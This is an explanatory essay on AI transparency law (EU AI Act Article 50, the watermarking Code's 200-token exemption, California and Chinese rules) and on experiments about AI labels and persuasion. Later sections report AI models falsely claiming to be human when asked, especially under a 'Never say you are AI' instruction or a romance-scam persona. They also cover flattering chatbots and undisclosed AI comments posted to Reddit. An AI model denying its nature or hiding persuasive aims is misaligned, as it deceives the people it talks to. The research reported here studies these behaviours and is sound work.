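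The company that trained the model may have no obligations in either case, because Article 50 covers AI systems and not the general-purpose models inside them. The parcel company can rely on its supplier's watermark, but it remains responsible for showing that the mark meets the law's requirements. OpenAI's and Mistral's API watermarks are off by default, so if a developer overlooks the setting, the parcel company could breach the law the first time its chatbot writes a long reply.

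The duty to inform people has applied to every chatbot on the EU market since 2 August 2026. The marking duty began on the same day for new systems, but a late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. A help chat that opened in 2025 has therefore had to show a notice since August and mark its text since December. Nobody has to mark text generated before 2 August.

The later date also applies to detectors. The European Commission holds that a mark without a means of detecting it does not satisfy Article 50(2). The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had begun marking Claude's output on 2 August without releasing a detector. This was not a breach for systems already on sale, because neither the mark nor the detector was due until December.

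Companies that break these rules risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a parcel company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures is the maximum, so a local courier with a turnover of €4 million risks a fine of at most €120,000.

National authorities enforce the rules for most chatbots. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as Anthropic's Claude app. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including a customer who thinks a company passed off a model as an employee in a help chat.

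### What counts as telling the customer

A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the other party is an AI. The test, borrowed from EU consumer law, is whether a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realise this. The provider has to work out who is likely to use the system and apply the test to an average member of that group. If the group is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect less of that average person.

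The European Commission would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its examples include a coding assistant open only to professional developers, an internal assistant for trained staff, and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. It lists helpdesk chatbots among the cases that do not qualify. The exception does not apply merely because most people now know chatbots exist, since they may still fail to recognise one.

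So the parcel company needs a clear notice, such as "You are interacting with an AI system". The word "assistant" is not enough, since it could describe a person, and neither is "Services on this website use AI", which doesn't identify the service. The company can't put the information only in its terms and conditions, and a watermark doesn't count because the customer cannot see it.

One prominent notice before the first message will usually be enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders where people are more vulnerable or more likely to be misled, for example when a chatbot gives health advice, acts as a companion or handles complaints. A chatbot that only tracks parcels probably needs only one notice, but one that also decides refund claims might need several. The chatbot must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

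When employees and a model both reply in a chat, the company has to disclose which replies are AI-generated, so a single line at the top saying that "some replies may use AI" looks inadequate. The company does not need to give notice for a reply that an employee has properly reviewed and sent as the customer's main contact. The Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the rule, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether an employee had read a draft before sending it.

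### Agents must say for whom they act

AI agents can also start conversations. A customer might ask an agent to move a delivery, and the agent might then write to an employee at the Leeds depot. Uuk reports that the Commission's AI Act Service Desk sees no need for a separate legal category for agents, because the Act's existing definitions cover them.

The European Commission asks more of agents than of ordinary chatbots. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for. If its developer can't predict whether it will interact with people or only with other software, the agent must be designed to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. It should also identify itself to its user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

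An opening like "I'm an AI agent acting for Anna Keller" would meet both requirements in about a dozen tokens. But anyone could type that sentence, so the Commission suggests that agents prove their identity where feasible, for example with electronic credentials stored in the EU's digital identity wallets. Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed similar IDs for AI systems.

The duty to name the person comes from the Commission's interpretation in its Guidelines, which are not binding. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The interpretation has a good practical reason behind it, because an employee asked to redirect a parcel needs to know whose parcel it is. It is harder to justify when someone uses an agent to ask a clinic an embarrassing question.

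### Labels on published text

Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. Messages in a private chat or a small closed group in a messaging app don't qualify. If someone asks a chatbot for a news summary and only that person sees it, the article doesn't require a label.

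Even very short messages can need a label. One of the Commission's examples, an AI-generated storm warning on a weather service's social media profile, might be only 20 words long. But the Commission excludes short texts that convey no real knowledge, opinions or facts, which presumably covers "Good morning, everyone!"

A deployer can skip the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer has to check the facts, not just the spelling. If an AI system rewrites the text after the review, the exception no longer applies.

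### How the 200-token line came about

The exemption from watermarking developed over three versions of the Code. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in December 2025, required a watermark in all AI-generated content. In its introduction, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues listed very short texts as an unsolved problem, because marking them would greatly reduce their quality or usefulness, and asked for technical advice, including on whether to set a threshold.

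That draft would also have required providers to offer a signed certificate for text that cannot carry metadata, a measure suited to short messages. The parcel company could have obtained a certified copy of its 30-token reply. But the certificate would have been a separate document, so it would not have helped a reader who had only the message.

In March 2026, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) made the certificate optional in the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explaining that they had made measures beyond the Act's requirements voluntary. They also exempted very short text, without setting a length limit. A text qualified if watermarking it could not meet the Code's reliability requirement, so the exemption would have shrunk automatically as a provider's watermark improved.

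The final Code of June 2026 replaced this test with a fixed threshold of 200 tokens and dropped the certificate. The stated reason also changed from quality to reliability, although Kalina Bontcheva cited quality again in the August interview with Euractiv. According to Uuk's summary of that interview, the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

A fixed length threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how predictable the text is. It exempts a 150-token poem that a provider could watermark well, yet requires a watermark on a 250-token list of delivery times, where the mark may be almost undetectable. The second draft would at least have exposed this problem by requiring providers to measure accuracy by both length and entropy. In the final version, Bontcheva and colleagues ask for measurements by "length, size, diversity, and semantics", but no longer by entropy.

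The expert study on text marking that the Commission ordered doesn't point clearly to 200 tokens either. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) notes that researchers rarely test texts shorter than 30 to 50 words (about 40 to 67 tokens), because performance drops sharply below that. It also suggests that texts of around 200 words (some 270 tokens) ought to support marking, which puts the Code's line between the two figures.

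Puccetti's study is more optimistic about short text than the test results justify. It rates watermarking as only "mildly reliant on length" and recommends it for assistants that help users with a particular product, like the parcel company's chat. But Nemecek and colleagues measured a detection rate of only 39% at 200 tokens. Puccetti's study also points out that many of the shortest texts appear so often, in so many places, that it makes little sense to attribute them to a person or a machine, which is a reason not to worry too much about them.

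Bontcheva and colleagues drafted the Code, and the AI Office intends to review it at least every two years. The 200-token threshold could remain until the summer of 2028 unless the Office acts sooner.

### Does the line apply to a message or a conversation?

Bontcheva and colleagues define very short text as "text shorter than 200 tokens" but don't explain where one text ends and the next begins. Their example of free-form text, "the text that is shown on a website or within a chat", could mean a single message or the whole conversation. Ten replies of 30 tokens add up to 300 tokens, so they all need a watermark if the limit applies to the conversation, but none of them does if it applies to each message.

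The European Commission distinguishes between sessions and outputs. Customers must be told once, at the start of a session, that they are talking to an AI. For generated content, the duty to inform people applies to "each output of an AI system". In a chat, "output" most naturally means one reply, so counting tokens by message is the better reading. However, the Commission never mentions a token count, and it wrote that passage to explain when people must receive information.

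On this reading, an agent that always answers briefly never has to watermark anything under the Code. It could send 100 replies of 150 tokens each, 15,000 tokens in total, and every reply would be exempt. A developer could guarantee this by capping the length of replies, a common setting in model APIs. The Commission warns against sham human review but not against keeping replies short to avoid the mark.

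The exemption for short outputs is harder to apply when a long answer is split into several chat bubbles. If the model writes 260 tokens and the company's software cuts them into four bubbles, the model has produced one output above the length threshold, and it should carry a watermark. If the software calls the model separately for each bubble, there are arguably four exempt outputs, though the customer sees the same thing.

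The Code also does not define a token, and each provider's software divides text differently, so it is unclear whose count applies. A reply of about 150 words might come to 190 tokens with one model and 210 with another. Text in many languages takes more tokens per word than English text, so a reply in Greek may cross the threshold with fewer words than one in English.

A conversation-based rule would have put little burden on providers, since a watermark like Anthropic's can stay on for short replies without making them worse. The Code could have required a watermark in every reply but reliable detection only for longer ones, so that short replies could still be pooled and tested together. The privacy objections to pooling are a reason for caution, but they concern who may run the test, which the drafters could have restricted separately.

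#### What the law still requires below 200 tokens

Following the Code is only one way to show compliance with the legal duty in Article 50(2), so a reply that the Code exempts may still be covered by the law. The European Commission places some very short outputs outside the marking duty, such as single words, image captions, button labels and similar short sequences of letters or numbers, because it considers that they have little to do with deception. A one-word chat reply seems to qualify, even though it may be the most important message in the conversation, such as "Yes" in answer to "Will you refund me?"

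The parcel message probably falls within Article 50(2) because, unlike a button label, it contains two full sentences that a customer is supposed to act on. But the law requires only what is technically feasible, and the Commission says that providers need not use methods that don't exist yet. A company that has signed the Code can cite the Code's exemption. A company that hasn't signed has to justify its approach another way, and the Commission expects it to compare its measures with the Code's.

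The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires at least one machine-readable marking technique but exempts very short text from watermarking, the only technique it requires for chat text. These provisions are in some tension, but the specific exemption presumably overrides the general rule, since the exemption would otherwise have no effect in a chat.

| AI-generated text | Notice that the customer is talking to an AI | Machine-readable mark |
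|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in a help chat | Required | Probably outside Article 50(2) |
| 30-token reply in a help chat | Required | Probably within Article 50(2), but the Code requires no watermark |
| 400-token reply in a help chat | Required | Watermark |
| 30-token reply that an employee reviews and sends | Not required | The Code requires no watermark |
| 30-token text in a PDF | Depends on how the customer gets it | Signed metadata |

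Two other exceptions matter for chat. The first covers standard editing, such as correcting grammar, and the Commission's list of examples also includes AI-generated translations. If an employee writes a reply in Polish and has a model translate it into German, the law doesn't require anyone to mark the translation. Claude marks translations anyway. Summaries do need a mark, and so do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning.

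The second is source code. Article 50(2) covers text in general, but the European Commission interprets it as excluding code, and the exclusion can extend to comments that form an integral part of the code. A coding assistant that answers with a ten-line function doesn't have to watermark the function, but a 300-token explanation above it would still be covered.

### California and China

California relies mainly on disclosure. Its bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A clear disclosure removes the liability. The law could apply if the parcel company's chatbot called itself Laura and persuaded customers to buy extra insurance, but probably not if it only told them where their parcels were. The EU would require a notice in both cases.

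A second Californian law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which offer human-like conversation to meet a user's social needs. Their operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user of this at least every three hours during a long conversation. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. The law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the parcel company.

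SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, looks more like Article 50(2). It requires providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to add hidden marks and offer a free public detection tool. The legislature moved the start date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The law's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its marking and detection duties cover only images, video and audio, so chat replies of any length don't need a mark.

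China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. Chatbots and writing tools must display a visible label, either in the text or in the interface around it, so a permanent "AI-generated" line beside the chat window can serve as the label for a one-word answer. Providers must also put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so in China too, a short message copied from a chat may carry no mark.

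China places much more responsibility on platforms and users. Platforms that distribute content must check files for the hidden label and show readers a notice if they find one. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI output. Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it. A user may ask a provider for output without a visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duties and then keep records of the request for at least six months.

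| Rules | Must a help chat disclose that it is an AI? | Must a short chat reply carry a hidden mark? | Duties of platforms that carry the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Yes | Not under the Code, if it is below 200 tokens | None, only encouragement |
| California, bot law | Only if it deceives people to make a sale or win a vote | No | None |
| California, SB 243 | No, because it covers companion chatbots | No | None |
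| California, SB 942 | No | No | None for plain text |
| China, labelling measures | Yes, with a visible label | Only if it is in a file with metadata | Check for labels and notify readers |

China's rules cover more of the people who handle a message after the model writes it than the EU's do. But they also have platforms judge text that carries no reliable mark, and a platform that labels short messages as "suspected" AI output will often be wrong. The EU avoids those mistakes by not giving platforms this duty.

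### Whom the EU's duties miss

Under the AI Act, a messaging platform that only carries other people's messages is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission "strongly encourages" platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but it can't fine them under the Act for removing the marks. The EU's Digital Services Act separately lists measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks, including prominent labels for deceptive images, audio and video, but not for text. A platform becomes a provider when it offers its own chatbot inside the app.

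People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. The Commission's examples include students who have a chatbot write their homework, and the same would apply to someone who has one write their dating-app messages. The chatbot's provider must still mark its output, but most dating-app messages are far below 200 tokens. The exemption doesn't cover people who use AI for work or regularly earn money from the activity, such as freelance writers.

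For a help chat, the most important gap may be in how the rules treat replies that a model writes and an employee sends. The customer is dealing with a person, so Article 50(1) doesn't require a notice. The replies are private, so Article 50(4) doesn't require a label. If each reply is under 200 tokens, the Code doesn't require a watermark. The company could therefore have a model write every reply without telling customers, as long as employees actually review the replies.

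The Act has no general open-source exception from Article 50, so a company that builds a chatbot from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, must add a notice and mark the output. But a developer that releases only the model has no duty under Article 50, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it or leave out the watermarking software. If a company modifies an existing AI system and offers the result under its own name, the European Commission treats it as the provider of a new system. Authorities can then hold that company responsible if they can find it.

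The first draft of the Code went further. Bontcheva and colleagues wanted developers to build a mark into an open model's weights during training, so that its text would carry the mark without extra software. They acknowledged that this could never be very secure, because the key comes with the model. Puccetti also recommends such marks for open models but considers them weaker than ordinary watermarks and more dependent on text length. The final Code doesn't require them. This matters little for 30-token messages, where they would be even less likely to work than ordinary watermarks.

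The Act does not exempt people who deceive deliberately. A fraudster abroad who runs a chatbot to collect fake customs fees from people in the EU breaks Article 50(1), because the Act applies to foreign providers whose output is used in the Union. But the fraudster is already breaking criminal law, and a fine based on turnover would do little to deter someone with no registered company.

The law also permits police and other authorities to use an AI system that doesn't identify itself, if legislation authorises this for investigating or preventing crime. The European Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example. The exception doesn't cover chatbots that let the public report crimes, so someone who reports a stolen parcel to a police chatbot must be told that it is an AI.

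### Do a few compliant companies write most AI text?

Defenders of the rules can reply that a law doesn't have to reach everyone to be useful. Most people get their AI text from a handful of large companies, and if those companies comply, most AI text will carry a mark. Anyone who wants to avoid the mark can, but few people will make the effort.

The first part of this argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. Puccetti describes ChatGPT as the most widely used chat service, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have all introduced text watermarks. But six of the nine chat services in Puccetti's table come from developers that have released model weights, although some of the six, such as Minerva and Bloom, are academic projects with few users. The study gives no market shares. The roughly 190 signatures on the Code don't settle the matter either, because they don't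 show how much text each signatory's models generate.

A company that has introduced a watermark may not mark all its text. Watermarking is opt-in in OpenAI's API, so messages in a help chat are marked only if the business running the chat knows about the setting and turns it on.

Even with full compliance, many replies would be unmarked because the Code doesn't require watermarks in replies under 200 tokens. Suppose that signatories' models wrote 90% of all chat replies, and that 60% of replies were under 200 tokens, as in the older public collections. The Code would then require a watermark in 36% of replies. If detectors caught 80% of those, they could identify about 29% of all replies. Current assistants write longer replies, with fewer than half under 200 tokens, so the Code would cover at least 45% of them at the same 90% share.

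The defenders' case looks stronger if one counts words instead of replies, because long replies contain most of the text. It is also stronger for text that people copy into essays, articles and reports, which tends to be long. It is weakest for customer service, where replies are short and businesses often get their models through an API.

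## What disclosure does to the person in the conversation

Most customer-service replies are too short to watermark reliably, so customers depend mainly on a notice that an AI is answering. The notice is meant to let people decide whether to deal with a machine and to make them harder to mislead. In experiments, many people do use it to decide, but knowing that an AI is talking usually does little to make its arguments less persuasive.

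### Labels and persuasion

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Participants did take in the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it.

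Those were single messages, and calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some distrust. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plainer label in a live chat. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points. With an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a permanent banner during it, the chatbot moved them by 13.1 points. The results rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

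Another group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had talked to an AI, but they didn't know what it was trying to do. The parcel company's customer may find "My instructions are to offer you a voucher before a refund" a more useful warning than "I'm an AI assistant."

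However, specific warnings don't always work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot that flattered its users. A basic AI notice didn't change users' perceptions of the chatbot on any measure. A warning about the flattery slightly lowered their trust but had little effect on whether the chatbot's advice swayed them. A company could also describe its instructions misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of those instructions to be binding and open to audit.

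Some earlier experiments found a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human. But people's ratings of a message don't always match its effect on their opinions, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the effect on opinions.

Labels make more difference to images than to text. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This may be because a photograph of a flooded depot is evidence of a flood only if someone took it at the depot, while the quality of an argument for buying parcel insurance doesn't depend on who wrote it.

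### When people think they are talking to a person

A notice can be more informative in customer service than it was in the policy chats. In a survey of 503 UK adults for *RealityTest* (2026), 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly when dealing with businesses. Two experiments tested whether a chatbot has more influence over people who think it is human, and their results conflict.

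In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a chatbot that argued against it. Some participants read that their partner was an AI, and others that it was an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and the description of the partner made no significant difference. But only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as a person, and 21% suspected an AI.

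In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to someone such as a journalist or a student. The second group also saw their partner as more neutral.

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of the people in that condition. Those who remained may have been easier to persuade, but the researchers found no differences in age, education or prior belief, so selection may not explain the result. They suggest that people distrust AI more when their health is at stake. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, also reports that an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive,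 though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

Both experiments used chatbots that corrected false beliefs, so more influence was good. If Ballot and colleagues are right, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice would also do more damage by posing as a nurse.

### When people can leave

The policy-chat experiment required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages. The largest effects of disclosure come from field experiments where customers could hang up.

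In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers. When chatbots identified themselves before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told were curt and saw the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was objectively competent.

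The drop was much smaller in a newer experiment with 11,000 truck drivers in China. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found that disclosure cut drivers' response rates by about 11% when a voice chatbot offered them freight. Unlike most customers who receive an unexpected sales call, the drivers had a business reason to listen.

Disclosure can also hurt the company's reputation. *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with real chatbot conversations. Disclosure lowered trust in the company, and with it people's intention to buy, even though the chatbot performed equally well either way. Trust fell even among people who already knew they were dealing with a chatbot.

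The timing of the notice matters, but these studies support different choices. Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure reduced the loss of sales. De Cicco and colleagues found that people with strong prejudices against non-human agents lost trust when the notice came during the conversation but not when it came beforehand. An early notice looks better for a help chat, and EU law requires notice by the first interaction anyway.

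Making disclosure compulsory doesn't remove the loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. But a general rule puts companies that disclose on an equal footing with their rivals.

A sale lost because of disclosure doesn't necessarily harm the customer. Some people refuse a service that would have helped them, while others avoid a pushy sales call. The strongest argument for disclosure is that it lets both groups make that choice knowing they are talking to a chatbot.

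### What people reveal, and what they remember

Supporters of early disclosure also worry about customers who tell a chatbot private things because they think it is an employee. The notice lets those customers hold back, but they may not want to. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo says that people open up more readily to a chatbot when they know it is a machine, because they expect it not to judge them. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study of 98 people in which those who confided in a chatbot benefited emotionally as much as those who confided in a person.

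A company can also weaken the notice's effect by making the chatbot seem human in other ways. Xu and colleagues found that interjections and filler words offset the drop in responses, and De Cicco and colleagues found that a sociable manner removed the loss of trust. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that people worry less about privacy and share more personal information when a chatbot seems more human. The parcel company could therefore comply with the disclosure rule and still get customers to reveal as much as before.

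People notice a prominent label in a short chat. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 97.8% of the group with only the AI label remembered it afterwards. Some may have guessed, because 29.5% of the unlabelled group also said they remembered one. If people who missed the label guessed at that rate, about 97% noticed it. But the label was a banner that stayed on the screen throughout a chat of a few messages. Fewer people would probably notice a single line that scrolls out of view during an hour-long conversation.

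*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions and found that people attached emotional significance to conversations with AI even though they knew it was artificial. Forgetting this may therefore not be the main problem in emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo and her colleague Linnea Laestadius argue in an opinion paper that regularly reminding people they are talking to an AI, as some US states require, may not reduce such attachment. They also fear that reminders could make isolated people feel even more alone. This harm is plausible but has not been measured, and it is much less of a concern when someone is asking about a parcel. Both researchers call for studies of when reminders help.

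### Do chatbots admit to being AI when asked?

A customer who missed the notice can still ask whether they are talking to an AI. For *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries read or heard part of a conversation and gave the next thing they would say to find out whether it was with an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of their replies. Other replies included "Are you married?" and "Can we video call?", and many didn't probe the other party's identity.

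The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, but no instruction about revealing its identity. These are the estimated shares of answers that clearly admitted to being AI:

| Developer | Models and disclosure rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 92%; Claude Opus 4.6: 66%; Claude Sonnet 4: 52% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 86%; o4-mini: 28%; GPT-4o: 13% |
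| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 55% |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small: 54%; Mistral Large: 8% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 41% |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B: 31%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 31%; Gemini 3 Flash: 23%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 13% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 23%; V3: 15% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 13% |

Most of these models now have successors, which may answer differently. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time with the least effective wordings. Across the full evaluation, the models falsely claimed to be human in 35% of responses and were evasive in another 20%.

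A company can also make a model much less likely to disclose that it is an AI with a one-sentence instruction. When the researchers told six of the best-performing text and speech models "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate was nearly 90% with no assigned role and below 5% with the instruction. Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose much more or much less often, depending on the subject.

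Other tests give similar results. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, as a romance scammer might. It then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and the models never admitted to being AI in any of the 300 answers. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models about their expertise without directly asking whether they were AI. They mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2% when they had one. On average, they mentioned it in 60.1% of answers as a financial adviser and 24.0% as a neurosurgeon.

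The European Commission expects chatbots to identify themselves whenever someone asks. The parcel company should therefore test its chatbot with the exact instructions it uses, asking the question the way its customers would. A label in the app is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

### The undisclosed comments on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were part of an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read the comments before posting them. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and The Decoder reports that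 the researchers' 1,783 comments received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, a draft paper estimated that the AI-generated comments were three to six times as persuasive as those by humans. This estimate deserves caution because the researchers decided not to publish. Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) adds that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

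Judging by the later experiments, an AI label might not have made the arguments much less convincing to people who read them. But it would have let users decide whether to reply. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes the moderators' complaint about this: "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI".

The coverage doesn't give the length of the comments, so it is unclear how many could have carried a detectable watermark on their own. Pooling each account's comments would have removed this problem. If the researchers used 40 accounts, each posted about 45 comments on average. Even at 30 tokens a comment, that is more than 1,300 tokens per account, about six times what the earlier green-list calculation required. But Google was the only large provider that watermarked chat text at the time.

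| Kind of marking | Would it have revealed the comments? |
|---|---|
| Watermark, one comment at a time | Only if the model had one, the comment was long enough and someone with the detector tested it |
| Watermark, all of an account's comments together | Probably, if the model had one and the researchers left most of the text unchanged |
| Signed metadata | No, because a Reddit comment has no file to hold it |
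| Signature in invisible characters | Only if the researchers left it in and Reddit preserved it |
| Provider's log | Possibly, if someone grew suspicious and the provider still had the text |
| Account label | Only if the researchers registered the accounts as bots or Reddit detected them |
| Notice in each comment | Yes, but the researchers chose not to include one |
| Personhood credential | No, though a small team would have struggled to get dozens of verified accounts |

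### Do people trust unmarked messages more?

The Reddit researchers would have left out any voluntary label, as a scammer would. If honest senders label their AI messages, readers might take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the message, which would help senders who hide their use of AI.

Evidence for this worry comes from fact-checking. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes the "implied truth effect", in which a platform marks some false news as false but misses the rest, and people then find the unmarked false stories more believable and are more willing to share them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that explaining the policy to readers doesn't remove the effect. A campaign telling people that "no label doesn't mean human" may therefore achieve little.

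The same paper describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when told that AI had written it, but only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Partial labelling makes such a mixture more obvious, so it could reduce trust in senders who disclose AI use but not in those who hide it.

Defenders of labelling can answer that some extra trust in unlabelled messages is justified. Suppose half of 1,000 messages come from AI and senders label four-fifths of those. Of the 600 unlabelled messages, 100, or 17%, are AI-written. If senders label only one-fifth, 44% of unlabelled messages are AI-written, and a missing label is very weak evidence that a person wrote the message. But the unlabelled AI messages will include most of those from people who want to deceive.

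The problem may also be smaller than the fact-checking result suggests, because an AI label doesn't tell people that a message is false. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, even telling people that a human expert had written the message raised its effect by only about one point compared with no label, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A missing label is a weaker hint that a human wrote the message, so it should matter less for policy arguments. It could matter more for health advice, given the results of Ballot and colleagues, and for romance scams, which depend on the victim believing they are talking to a person.

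A help chat can avoid the problem of unmarked messages by labelling every message as coming from either the AI or an employee. A messaging app can't do this for strangers' messages, because it doesn't know whether a person or an AI wrote them. It could show "origin unknown" instead, but people would probably stop noticing a label that appeared on nearly every message.
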